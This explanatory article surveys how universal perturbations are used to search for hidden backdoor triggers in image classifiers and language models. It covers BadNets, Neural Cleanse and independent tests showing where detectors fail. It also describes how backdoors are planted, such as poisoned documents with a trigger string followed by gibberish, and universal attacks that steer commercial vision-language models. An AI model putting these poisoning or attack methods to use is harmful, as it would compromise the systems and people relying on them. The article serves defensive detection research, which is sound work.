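# Universal perturbations as a search method for unknown misbehavior triggers

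## What does it mean to search for misbehavior with one perturbation for all inputs?

A universal perturbation is a single fixed change, made either to a machine-learning model's inputs or to the numbers it computes internally, that alters the model's behavior on most inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues introduced the idea in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), where they computed one faint pattern of pixel changes that made an image classifier mislabel most of the photographs it was added to. Researchers have since used the same kind of optimization to look for problems already in a model, particularly planted behavior that ordinary testing does not reveal. A more ambitious use is to look for unwanted behavior that nobody has described in advance, which is harder because such behavior is difficult to recognize without a description.

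### Triggers, backdoors and target behaviors

A backdoor (some papers write "trojan") is a behavior that a model has been trained to show only under a particular condition. The trigger is this condition, usually some feature of the input. The behavior itself is called the target behavior.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built an early image example. They took training pictures for a detector of US traffic signs, made copies with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on the sign, and relabeled the stop signs in those copies as speed-limit signs. The model they trained on the mixture classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. When they stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The square is the trigger, the wrong label is the target behavior, and the learned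 link between the two is the backdoor. On clean pictures the model averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for a model trained without the altered copies, so a buyer who tested it on ordinary street scenes would have had no reason to reject it.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on data that included a few hundred poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained normal prose, then a trigger string, then several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). The trained models wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked in every model size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training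 tokens.

Testing can miss a rare behavior because it covers far fewer inputs than deployment does. If a behavior appears on one input in a million, a tester who tries 1,000 independent inputs has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it, and needs roughly three million inputs for a 95% chance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At one billion queries a day, the behavior would appear about a thousand times.

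As a partial remedy, Jones and colleagues measure how probable the bad output is for each test query, even where it never appears, and extrapolate from the riskiest queries to much larger numbers of queries. That works when risk rises gradually toward the worst queries, but a well-made backdoor may not produce such a gradient. In a second experiment, where the trigger switched a model from English to German, Souly and colleagues found that similar-looking strings did not set it off. Letting the model write freely is not much help either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that of 512 free generations from a model with a planted backdoor about Harry Potter fandom, one was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it.

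### Fitting a change to one input, or to all of them

Researchers can use an optimizer to search for a trigger instead of waiting to come across one. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations, nearly all of them differentiable, so a computer can calculate how the output would change if any number earlier in the chain changed slightly. Training uses this to adjust the network's weights, but a search for perturbations keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input.

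The searcher first picks an outcome, say the label "speed limit" for a picture of a stop sign, and writes a loss, a number that falls as the model comes closer to that outcome. A forward pass through the network gives the loss. A backward pass gives its derivative with respect to every pixel. The searcher moves each pixel a little way in the direction that lowers the loss, trims the total change back to an allowed size, and repeats. For a single picture $x$ the problem is

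$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon,$$

where $f$ is the model, $y$ the chosen outcome, $\delta$ the change and $\varepsilon$ the limit on its size. Without the limit, the optimizer could paint a speed-limit sign over the whole picture, and the model would be right to call it one.

Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, call this per-instance generation, since every new picture needs a new optimization. The universal version fits one $\delta$ to a whole set of pictures:

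$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon.$$

A searcher who isn't looking for a particular outcome can require only that the output change. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues defined universality in this untargeted form. The perturbation must stay within its size limit and satisfy $\Pr[f(x+\delta)\neq f(x)]\ge 1-\alpha$ for images drawn from the natural distribution, where $\alpha$ is the largest share of images allowed to keep their label. The share whose label changes is the fooling rate.

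Searching for one change that works across inputs suits backdoor detection because attackers generally want a trigger that works on any input. Wang, Yao and colleagues write in *Neural Cleanse* that a backdoor trigger sends arbitrary images to the same label, whereas a modification crafted for one image has no effect on others. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) expresses the trigger's property as $f(\pi(x))=y_t$ for most clean inputs $x$, where $\pi$ applies the trigger and $y_t$ is the target label. A targeted universal perturbation has to meet almost the same condition. Trigger inversion, which reconstructs a possible trigger by optimization, is therefore a search for universal perturbations that move clean images into a target class, as *BEAGLE* (2023) describes it.

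A fixed change also has a practical advantage, because the searcher can test it on new inputs that weren't used in the optimization and count how often it works. A change that exploits some quirk of the original images will fail this test. Passing shows that the effect is general, but not that anyone planted it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fooled classifiers that had no backdoors.

### Three search problems

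What a searcher can optimize depends on what they know at the start.

| What the searcher knows | Objective | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| The target behavior, but not the trigger | Make the known target as likely as possible across many inputs | A candidate trigger for that target |
| A short list that contains the target, such as a classifier's labels | Solve the same problem once per entry, penalizing large changes, and compare the results | A suspect entry, with a candidate trigger |
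| Neither the target nor the trigger | Change the model's output or later activations as much as possible, at a fixed perturbation size | A set of altered behaviors for someone to inspect |

The Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition for language models, asked entrants to find triggers for known target strings. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) explains that entrants received a model with 1,000 planted triggers spread evenly over 100 target strings. They were given every target string and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. Knowing the target string makes the loss easy to define, because it can be based on how probable the model makes that string when a candidate phrase is in the prompt.

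With a classifier the target is unknown, but it has to be one of the labels. Wang and colleagues therefore treat each label $y_t$ in turn as if it were the target and solve

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \ell\big(y_t,\,f(A(x,m,\Delta))\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

over a set of clean images. Here $A$ pastes the pattern $\Delta$ onto the image through a mask $m$, and the second term penalizes a large mask. If one label needs a far smaller patch than the others, they suspect a shortcut that somebody trained in. The list does have to be short. On a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels the procedure took 14.6 seconds per label and 5.2 hours in all, and a language model has no comparable list of everything it might write.

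When neither end is known, the searcher has no outcome to put into the loss. One substitute is sheer size of effect. The 2024 post *Mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors* adds a vector $\theta$ of fixed length $R$ at an early layer of a language model and chooses it to disturb a later layer as much as possible. With the simplest settings the objective is

$$\max_{\lVert\theta\rVert_2=R}\ \sum_{i}\sum_{t}\big\lVert Z_{i,t}(\theta)-Z_{i,t}(0)\big\rVert_2^2,$$

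where $Z_{i,t}$ is the later layer's activation vector for prompt $i$ at token position $t$. Nothing in this formula refers to harm, or to any behavior at all. A person has to read what the altered model writes and decide whether it matters.

Some methods fall between the rows. The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) describes an image method that looks for a change that makes the predictions for all images similar, whatever the resulting label. For text, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) maximizes a score for the maliciousness of the output, so the searcher only needs to know the general kind of misbehavior. The tool BAIT searches for the hidden target text instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the possible start of the target and checks whether the model then completes the same sequence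 regardless of the prompt. This reduces an open-ended search to a finite list of starting tokens, but it assumes that the target is a fixed text. BAIT won both language-model rounds of TrojAI, a US government competition in backdoor detection, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026).

Most published successes belong to the first two rows of the table. For language models, optimizing the trigger and the target together, an obvious approach to the third row, makes the objective oscillate without settling on either, as *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) notes.

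### Pixels, tokens and activations

Where the searcher applies the perturbation matters as much as the objective. Pixels are the easy case because a small change in brightness still gives a valid pixel, so the optimizer can follow the gradient in small steps.

Text cannot be changed in arbitrarily small steps, because a point halfway between the vectors that represent two tokens does not correspond to any text. Search methods can use the gradient to suggest replacements, but they still have to choose among whole tokens, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $3\times10^{23}$ five-token strings. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives this large discrete space as one reason why detection methods built for images do not carry over to language models.

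Activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output, are continuous even in a language model. A fixed vector added to them is called a steering vector. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) give the main argument for perturbing activations instead of inputs. There are too many possible inputs to search exhaustively, but a model's internal representations are more compressed and abstract, so a failure that is hard to trigger by changing the input may be easier to trigger by changing the activations. They apply this idea to training, teaching a model to behave well while an adversary perturbs its activations.

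A search over pixels or tokens yields a candidate trigger, an input that anyone can test on the unmodified model, while a search over activations yields a behavior without an input that causes it. Such an input may not exist, since, as Casper and colleagues note, real inputs cannot produce every internal state. A commenter on *Mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors* made a similar objection, that vectors found this way may show how a network could be made to work instead of how it works now.

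Even when a model has a real backdoor, perturbing its activations can produce the backdoor's target behavior without revealing the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters in which a fixed token sequence makes the model continue English prompts in French or German. It found separate internal features for detecting the trigger and for tracking the output language, and activating some features produced the foreign language with no trigger present. An activation search could therefore find the language switch but not the trigger. However, the searcher can run the altered model on many prompts to learn whether the effect is systematic, which matters for subtle misbehavior such as occasional sabotage in code.

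### False positives and coverage

How far anyone can rely on such a search depends on its false positives and its coverage. A false positive is a reported hidden behavior or trigger that the model does not have in ordinary use. Coverage is the share of the model's hidden behaviors that the search would find. Reporting more candidates usually increases both coverage and the number of false positives.

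False positives can reflect normal model behavior. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, gives the letters "tq" as an example of a planted trigger, which makes a backdoored classifier call a sentence negative. A search on a sentiment classifier might instead return the word "magnificent", which pushes sentences toward "positive". That word passes the universality test, but the model is responding to it correctly, and *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* recommends excluding such words from the search. Other cases are debatable. On the face-recognition model, Wang and colleagues correctly flagged the one label with a backdoor and also flagged 23 labels without one. They defend the extra flags as useful warnings because those labels are easier to reach than the rest. That is a fair point about robustness, but an auditor looking for tampering would have 24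 flagged labels to check, only one of which has a backdoor.

Language models add a further complication because some inputs, called unintended triggers, can produce the target behavior even though nobody trained the model to respond to them. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, the organizers separately scored whether a proposed phrase produced the target string and how closely it matched a planted trigger, measured by word overlap. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports best matching scores of about 0.17, compared with 0.14 for random guesses, and far better results at producing the targets. An unintended trigger is a valid finding if the searcher claims only that it makes the model write the target string, but a false positive if the searcher claims that it is the phrase the attacker planted.

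Neither measure can be computed on an ordinary model. Computing coverage requires a count of all the hidden behaviors, which would make the search unnecessary. Identifying a false positive requires the same knowledge, because an odd result could be an artifact or a real behavior nobody has seen before. Researchers therefore plant behaviors in a model and score the search against them, ideally with a clean copy of the model for comparison. Wang and colleagues did this with six backdoored models and their clean counterparts, and their method distinguished the two groups without error.

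A score like this applies only to hidden behaviors that resemble the planted ones. Wang and colleagues search for triggers that are small, fixed and effective on nearly every image, and the white squares they put in the corner of a picture have all three properties. There is no reason to expect the same of misbehavior that arises by accident in training.

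## What do universal perturbations find in image classifiers that have no hidden trigger?

A search for hidden triggers needs a control that runs the same optimization on a model where nobody has planted one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues provided one for image classifiers in 2016, before researchers began using the method to look for backdoors. They found universal perturbations for all six networks they tried.

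### The founding experiment

The algorithm looks for a perturbation within the size limit $\varepsilon$ that has a fooling rate of at least $1-\alpha$. Each photograph can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. The classifier divides this space into regions with different labels, and the decision boundary is the surface where the label changes.

The algorithm starts with $\delta=0$ and goes through a set of training images one at a time. It adds the current $\delta$ to image $x_i$. If the label has already changed, it moves on to the next image. If not, it looks for the shortest further push that takes the image across the boundary,

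$$\Delta\delta_i=\arg\min_{r}\lVert r\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x_i+\delta+r)\neq f(x_i),$$

and adds this push to $\delta$. The sum may now be too large, so the algorithm projects it back, which means replacing it with the nearest vector that respects the size limit. When the limit applies to the largest change in any pixel, projection simply clips every pixel's change to at most $\varepsilon$. Clipping can undo an earlier success, and so can a push made for a later image. The algorithm therefore passes over the set several times, and it stops once $\delta$ changes the labels of the required share of images. It makes no attempt to find the smallest perturbation that would do the job.

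Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed universal perturbations for networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They built each perturbation from 10,000 training images, ten per category, and tested it on 50,000 validation images. They allowed each pixel value to change by at most 10 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is hard to see. The table gives the share of validation images whose predicted label changed.

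| Network | With its own perturbation | With VGG-19's perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 64.0% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 57.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 58.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 53.6% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% |

On the 10,000 images the algorithm had used, the rates were within two percentage points of these, so all six perturbations would have passed a searcher's test on new inputs. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, which left at least half of the categories without an example, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation set.

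Perturbations computed for one network also worked on networks of different design, as the right-hand column shows for VGG-19. Other pairings had lower success rates, down to 39.2% for GoogLeNet's perturbation on VGG-16.

The researchers then tried to remove this weakness by retraining VGG-F. They computed ten perturbations for the network, added one of them to each training image with probability one half, and trained for five more passes over the data. A new perturbation computed for the retrained network fooled it on 76.2% of validation images, down from 93.7% before retraining. After a second round the rate was 80.0%, and further rounds did no better than the first. Retraining should have worked better if the perturbations had exploited only a few isolated flaws. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025), which proposes another defense, also treats such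 perturbations as a sign of systemic vulnerabilities in a model.

### Many perturbations, few outcomes

The algorithm's result depends on the order in which it visits the images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the order and obtained five perturbations for GoogLeNet. The normalized inner product of any two, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, was at most 0.1, so by that measure the perturbations were almost unrelated. A classifier therefore has many universal perturbations, and a search returns one of them largely by chance.

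*NAG* (Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues, 2017) described the same method differently, reporting that repeated runs gave very similar perturbations. Its pictures of several runs on GoogLeNet look much alike. The two descriptions are probably compatible, because an inner product compares patterns pixel by pixel, so a texture and a slightly shifted copy of it can score near zero while looking the same. Shifted copies can also have the same effect. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) found that universal perturbations kept some of their power when shifted horizontally and vertically, whereas perturbations fitted to a single image fell to chance level when shifted by more than eight pixels. A searcher who treats nearly perpendicular vectors as separate discoveries will therefore overestimate how many distinct patterns the search has found.

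The labels that universal perturbations produce vary less than the perturbations themselves. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph for GoogLeNet with an arrow from each category to the label that most of its images received after perturbation. The graph had separate clusters, each with most arrows pointing to a single label, which they called a dominant label. Nobody had chosen these labels in advance. The researchers suggested that dominant labels occupy large regions of image space, which would make them easy to reach from almost anywhere in it.

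"Few" can still mean more than a hundred labels. Mopuri and colleagues found that, with the original method, 173 of the 1,000 labels accounted for 95% of VGG-F's predictions on perturbed validation images. A perfect classifier would need 950 on the clean images, since the validation set has equal numbers of each category. They also trained a network to generate perturbations and rewarded it for varying their effects, which raised the count to 257. For ResNet-50, increasing the weight on diversity a hundredfold raised the count from 253 labels to 348 but lowered the fooling rate from 89.0% to 76.3%.

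This makes it harder to discover unknown behavior by running an undirected search many times. Each run may give a new vector, but the vectors will tend to lead to the labels that are easiest to reach. Those labels may include a backdoor's target, since planting a backdoor makes its target easier to reach, but they will also include labels that nobody has tampered with.

### Correlated boundaries and class features

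Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave a geometric explanation for why one small change works on thousands of unrelated photographs. They first compared universal perturbations with random noise. On CaffeNet, a universal perturbation of Euclidean length 2,000 (a typical image has length 50,000) changed 85% of labels, while random vectors of the same length changed 10%. They calculated that a random vector would need a length of about 20,000 to change a typical image's label. If the decision boundaries near different images were unrelated, even the best universal perturbation would have to be about that long. The boundaries must therefore share some orientation.

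To check this, the researchers found the shortest push over the boundary for each of many validation images. Each push is perpendicular to the boundary where it crosses, so it shows the boundary's orientation there. They scaled these vectors to length one, stacked them as the columns of a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how much the vectors lie along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Singular values decline slowly for random vectors, but these dropped quickly, so most of the vectors lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image space.

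To test whether this subspace accounts for the fooling, the researchers drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the space spanned by the first 100 of these directions. It fooled the network on nearly 38% of images not used to find the subspace, compared with 10% for a random vector from the whole space. The algorithm's 85% is higher still because it picks a good direction within the subspace instead of a random one. The control is convincing evidence of where universal perturbations lie, but it doesn't explain why training produces boundaries that line up in this way or what the shared directions represent.

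A later explanation, based on the classes, comes from *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020). Zhang, Benz and colleagues compared the network's logits, the raw scores it computes for all labels, for the photograph alone, the perturbation alone, and their sum. The part whose logits correlate more strongly with those of the sum contributes more to the result. They checked this measure by adding together 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the label of one of the two photographs, and the higher correlation identified that photograph 96% of the time.

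In an example from Zhang and colleagues, adding moderate random noise to a photograph barely changed the network's scores (a correlation of 0.91). When they instead added a universal perturbation optimized for the label "sea lion" on VGG-19, the scores for the perturbed picture followed those for the perturbation alone, and their correlation with the scores for the photograph was close to zero. They concluded that a universal perturbation consists of features of the class it leads to, and that the photograph behaves like noise around them. The effect was weaker for untargeted perturbations and absent for perturbations fitted to one image. The network responded to the latter on their own as it does to noise, and they worked only in combination with that image.

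If photographs act only as background noise, any varied collection of them should work for the optimization. Zhang and colleagues tested this with eight target labels. On GoogLeNet, perturbations built from ImageNet's own pictures moved an average of 59.9% of test images into the chosen class, and perturbations built from COCO, a collection assembled for object detection, moved 59.8%. With pictures of places, the averages on five networks ranged from 43% for AlexNet to 73% for VGG-16. These were standard networks without planted triggers, so someone who searched them using the eight labels would have found eight perturbations that worked like triggers even though none had been planted.

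The features in universal perturbations are real evidence for a class, but only a narrow part of what a network uses to recognize it. Park and colleagues optimized perturbations toward ten broad classes and could see bird shapes, dog heads and outlines of cars in them. When they cut out small patches and tested each one alone, the most effective patches were also the most recognizable. But the perturbations carried surprisingly little useful information. To measure this, the researchers gave training images random target labels, added the perturbation for the assigned label to each image, and trained a new network on the result. Because the labels were random, the network could learn about the classes only from the perturbations. It then classified 23.2% of ordinary test images correctly, where guessing would get 10%. With perturbations fitted to single images, the same experiment gave 74.5%.

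The geometric and feature accounts are reasonably compatible. If the classifier treats a pattern as evidence for "sea lion" on any background, adding that pattern would push many different images across their boundaries in a similar direction. On either account, the search has found a pattern that the classifier has become too sensitive to through ordinary training.

An effect specific to one network can evidently arise without tampering, so trying a pattern on a second, independently trained network may not show whether it is natural or planted. That test assumes that a planted trigger would work only on the tampered model, while a natural pattern would also work on others. But the sea lion perturbation for VGG-19 changed the labels of 35% of images on ResNet-152 and turned only 0.01% of them into sea lions.

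### Vision-language models

The networks in these experiments are old and small by current standards, but universal perturbations also work on vision-language models, which make up most of today's image systems. In these models, an image encoder passes its output to a language model that answers in text.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models*, tested five open models, including Qwen2.5-VL in the paper's current version. They optimized a perturbation to change certain activations in the middle layers of the image encoder as much as possible, without using any text or the language model. A search for an unknown trigger with an unknown target would have a similar objective. With pixel changes of up to 16 out of 255, between 90% and 97.5% of the models' answers about the main object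 in a picture changed noticeably in meaning. When a model answered the same question about the same clean picture twice, between 3.5% and 42.5% of answers changed noticeably in meaning.

The search mostly made the models break down. Two of them often wrote repetitive or meaningless phrases, and one of these, LLaVA-1.5, fell from 80.0 to 0.3 on a standard test of questions about images. The encoders' activations became nearly the same whatever the picture showed. Maximizing the size of the effect had led the optimizer to blot out the image, which is a serious weakness but not a hidden behavior in any useful sense.

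Perturbations also transfer between modern encoders. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) tested this on CLIP, a family of encoders trained to match pictures with captions and widely used inside vision-language models. They built a single perturbation that changed pixel values by at most 12 out of 255. Across eight image datasets, it removed an average of 75.6% of the original accuracy of nine encoders that were not used to build it. On complete vision-language models, the reduction ranged from 4% to 67%, depending on the model and the task.

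The patterns themselves fit the feature account. Many looked to humans like buildings mixed with nonsense text, although the objective had named no target. CLIP encoders, however, matched them with unrelated things, such as cheese. Encoders trained on remote-sensing images produced patterns that looked like those images. The perturbations thus reflect what a model was trained on, but an auditor could easily misinterpret them by eye.

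Changing what a model writes is much easier than making it write something in particular. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) scored the two separately on 6,615 pairs of answers, each with one answer to a clean picture and one to its perturbed version. An automatic text comparison counted 66.4% of the answers as changed. Only 50 of the 6,615 answers to perturbed pictures (0.756%) contained any trace of the content the researchers had tried to insert, and two of those contained it word for word.

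Some of this gap arises because Liu and Lao chained two earlier techniques, and the second partly erases the details of the intended message. BLIP-2, which supplied a third of the answers, showed no change, yet Huang and colleagues' perturbation lowered its score on a captioning test by 64%. The low figures are therefore weak evidence of how well the models would resist a better attack. But they do show why a high rate of changed answers should not be mistaken for a high rate of some specific misbehavior.

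Other methods can produce specific outcomes. In *CaptionFool*, Parekh (2026) altered 7 of the 577 patches that image-captioning models divide a picture into, using the same alteration for every picture. The models then produced the caption Parekh had chosen, including offensive ones, in 94% to 96% of cases. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) fitted one perturbation per target on open encoders, then added it to new pictures to steer commercial models toward describing the target. Their success rate was 23.7 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier universal method on GPT-4o and 19.9 points higher on Gemini-2.0.

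Those commercial models are no longer current. For newer ones, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% across three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. It made a separate perturbation for each image, which is an easier task. Recent models are still sensitive to small pixel changes, but this result does not establish how well a single fixed perturbation would work against them.

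### Why success is weak evidence

Let $B$ be the hypothesis that a model has a backdoor, and $E$ the observation that a search has found a universal perturbation that works on new inputs. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{\Pr(B\mid E)}{\Pr(\neg B\mid E)}=\frac{\Pr(E\mid B)}{\Pr(E\mid\neg B)}\cdot\frac{\Pr(B)}{\Pr(\neg B)}.$$

The observation changes the odds only if it is more likely for a backdoored model than for a clean one. Within the size limits used in these experiments, a competent search succeeds on nearly every clean image model, so the first ratio on the right is close to one and the odds barely change. A successful universal perturbation is therefore not by itself evidence of a hidden trigger, even when it produces one specific and alarming output, as Parekh's did.

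The obvious way to tell a backdoored classifier from a clean one is to measure how large a change the search needs. Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) observed in *Universal Soldier* that backdoored classifiers need smaller universal perturbations than clean ones, because the optimizer tends to find the shortcut that the backdoor created. They built a detector on this difference and tested it on 240 models. Neural Cleanse relies on the same idea when it compares patch sizes across labels. Any such comparison depends on how small a perturbation can be in a clean model of the same kind. For captioning models, Parekh's seven patches are already very small, at about 1.2% of the picture.

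## Can the search find a backdoor planted in an image classifier?

Neural Cleanse, a detector that Wang and colleagues published in 2019, judges whether the perturbation for one label is suspiciously small by comparing it with those for the model's other labels. A clean copy of the same model would be the natural comparison, but someone who has downloaded a classifier rarely has one.

### The search and the outlier test

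For each label, the method searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier give pictures that label. The search relies on most labels having no backdoor. The patch for a backdoored label should then be smaller than most of the others, because it can be no larger than the planted trigger.

The mask $m$ sets how much of the pattern $\Delta$ shows at each point. The patch changes the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, in each color channel $c$, to

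$$x'_{i,j,c}=(1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c}+m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}.$$

A mask value of 0 keeps the original pixel and a value of 1 replaces it. Values in between let the optimizer shrink the mask by gradient descent. The size of the patch is the sum of the mask values.

If the objective's weight $\lambda$ on this size is too low, the patch spreads across the picture, and if the weight is too high, the patch stops working. Wang and colleagues adjust the weight during the optimization so that each patch moves more than 99% of the clean pictures to its target class. The sizes are then comparable because all the patches succeed at about the same rate.

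One optimization per label gives a list of sizes $s_1,\dots,s_K$. To decide whether one of them is abnormally small, Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. The anomaly index of label $k$ is

$$I_k=\frac{\lvert s_k-\operatorname{med}(s)\rvert}{1.4826\cdot\operatorname{med}_j\lvert s_j-\operatorname{med}(s)\rvert}.$$

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The method flags any label whose size is below the median and whose index is above 2.

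Wang and colleagues interpret an index above 2 as a probability of more than 95% that the label is an outlier, which overstates the evidence. If the sizes were normally distributed, about 2.3% of clean labels would fall more than two standard deviations below the center, so a clean model with ten labels would have about a one-in-five chance of raising at least one alarm. The 2.3% is the chance that a clean label looks suspicious, which is different from the chance that a suspicious label has a backdoor.

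### An example with ten labels

Suppose the search on an invented ten-label classifier gives masks of sizes 20, 82, 85, 88, 90, 91, 94, 96, 99 and 103. The median is 90.5. The distances from the median, in the same order, are 70.5, 8.5, 5.5, 2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 3.5, 5.5, 8.5 and 12.5, and their median is 5.5. The smallest mask therefore has an index of

$$\frac{70.5}{1.4826\times5.5}\approx8.6,$$

far above the threshold. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the same mask would be less than three standard deviations below the mean, because a single extreme value pulls the mean toward itself and inflates the standard deviation. Medians avoid this problem.

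Suppose a clean classifier gives the same sizes except that the smallest mask is 70 instead of 20. Neither median changes, and the index is $20.5/8.15\approx2.5$, so Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor that does not exist. A mask of 70 is only 15% smaller than the next one, but the other nine are so close together that Neural Cleanse flags anything below about 74. The index measures how unusual a label is within its own model, and one label may be somewhat easier to reach than the others even without a backdoor.

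*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) proves that the test is useless for a classifier with only two labels. The median of two sizes is halfway between them, so both are equally far from it. Each distance divided by the median distance is 1, whatever the sizes are, so the index is always $1/1.4826$, or 0.67. Neural Cleanse therefore passes every two-class model, including one with an obvious backdoor.

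### What Neural Cleanse detected and reconstructed

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. They planted the backdoors in four of them with Gu and colleagues' method, using a white square that covered about 1% of the picture as the trigger. The other two models came from a different research group, whose attack uses a trigger that is designed to excite particular neurons and covers 7% of the picture. The index was above 3 for all six backdoored models and below 2 for their six clean counterparts.

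The test was less accurate on individual labels. It falsely flagged 23 labels on the 1,283-person face model and one on a model from the second group. Wang and colleagues also tried a faster procedure on the 1,283-person model, stopping the optimization early and finishing it only for the 100 most suspicious labels and 100 random ones. This cut the time from 5.2 hours to 1.3. The index of the backdoored label barely changed, but the number of false flags fell from 23 to 9, so the number of flagged labels depends partly on how the searcher runs the test.

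The search also returns a candidate trigger. The table compares the mask sizes of the planted and reconstructed triggers.

| Model | Planted trigger | Reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces of 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces of 65 people | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces of 2,622 people, square trigger | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces of 2,622 people, watermark trigger | 3,598 | 574.2 |

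In the first four models, the reconstructed patch appeared in the right corner and looked roughly like the white square. In the last two, it appeared in a different place, looked different and was a small fraction of the original trigger's size. All six reconstructed patches still caused the models to assign the target label to more than 97.5% of pictures. The penalty on size partly explains the mismatch, since it removes any pixels that the backdoor does not need. A network may also learn to respond to a slightly different pattern from the one the attacker used in training.

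Even if a reconstructed patch is an effective substitute for the planted trigger, testing a repair with the patch alone can make the model look safer than it is. On the model with the square trigger, Wang and colleagues switched off the 30% of neurons in one layer that responded most to the reconstructed patch. The patch's success rate dropped to 10.1%, but the planted trigger still worked on 87.3% of pictures. Retraining worked better. Wang and colleagues added the reconstructed patch to a fifth of the pictures in a small training set, kept the correct labels and trained for one pass. This reduced the planted trigger's success rate to 6.7% or less in every model.

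The test also fails when the planted trigger is too large, because the mask for its label grows with the trigger until it is no longer unusually small. On the traffic-sign model, whose pictures are 32 pixels wide, the test failed once the white square was more than 14 pixels wide. Wang and colleagues could still detect triggers covering 39% of the picture on the 1,283-person model, but the limit was 18% on the ten-digit model. They explain that classifiers with more labels need larger patches for their clean labels, so a larger trigger can still be unusually small by comparison.

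The outlier test can also miss backdoors when there are many of them. Once more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign labels had a backdoor, small masks were too common to stand out. The optimization still worked, and someone looking at the patches could have recognized the triggers. In another experiment, nine triggers in different positions all led to the same label, and each run of the search found only one. It took three rounds of searching and retraining to bring each trigger's success rate below 5%. Reconstructing one trigger is therefore little indication of how many others there are.

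### Independent tests

Qiu and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on backdoors it should have been able to find. The triggers were small and fixed, covered 3.5% of the picture, and worked more than 99% of the time. The researchers trained a clean model and a backdoored one for each of the eight pairings of four deeper networks (VGG-19, ResNet-101, Inception-v4 and ResNeXt-152) with two datasets, the traffic signs and CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures in ten categories.

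Neural Cleanse classified both the clean and the backdoored model correctly in only one of the eight pairs, VGG-19 on CIFAR-10. On traffic signs, it flagged both versions of VGG-19 and both versions of ResNet-101. In the other five pairs, it flagged neither version. Its verdict therefore did not distinguish the backdoored model from the clean one in seven of the eight pairs, although counting only detected backdoors would give it three successes.

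One clean and one backdoored model per pair is a small sample, and other optimizer settings might have succeeded in some cases. The failures are still hard to dismiss because the triggers were so simple. Neural Cleanse was also the most robust of the three detectors that Qiu and colleagues examined. Another, ABS, looks for single neurons that control a label and uses them to reconstruct triggers. It missed backdoors when the attacker altered 11% of the training pictures, even though the triggers worked nearly every time.

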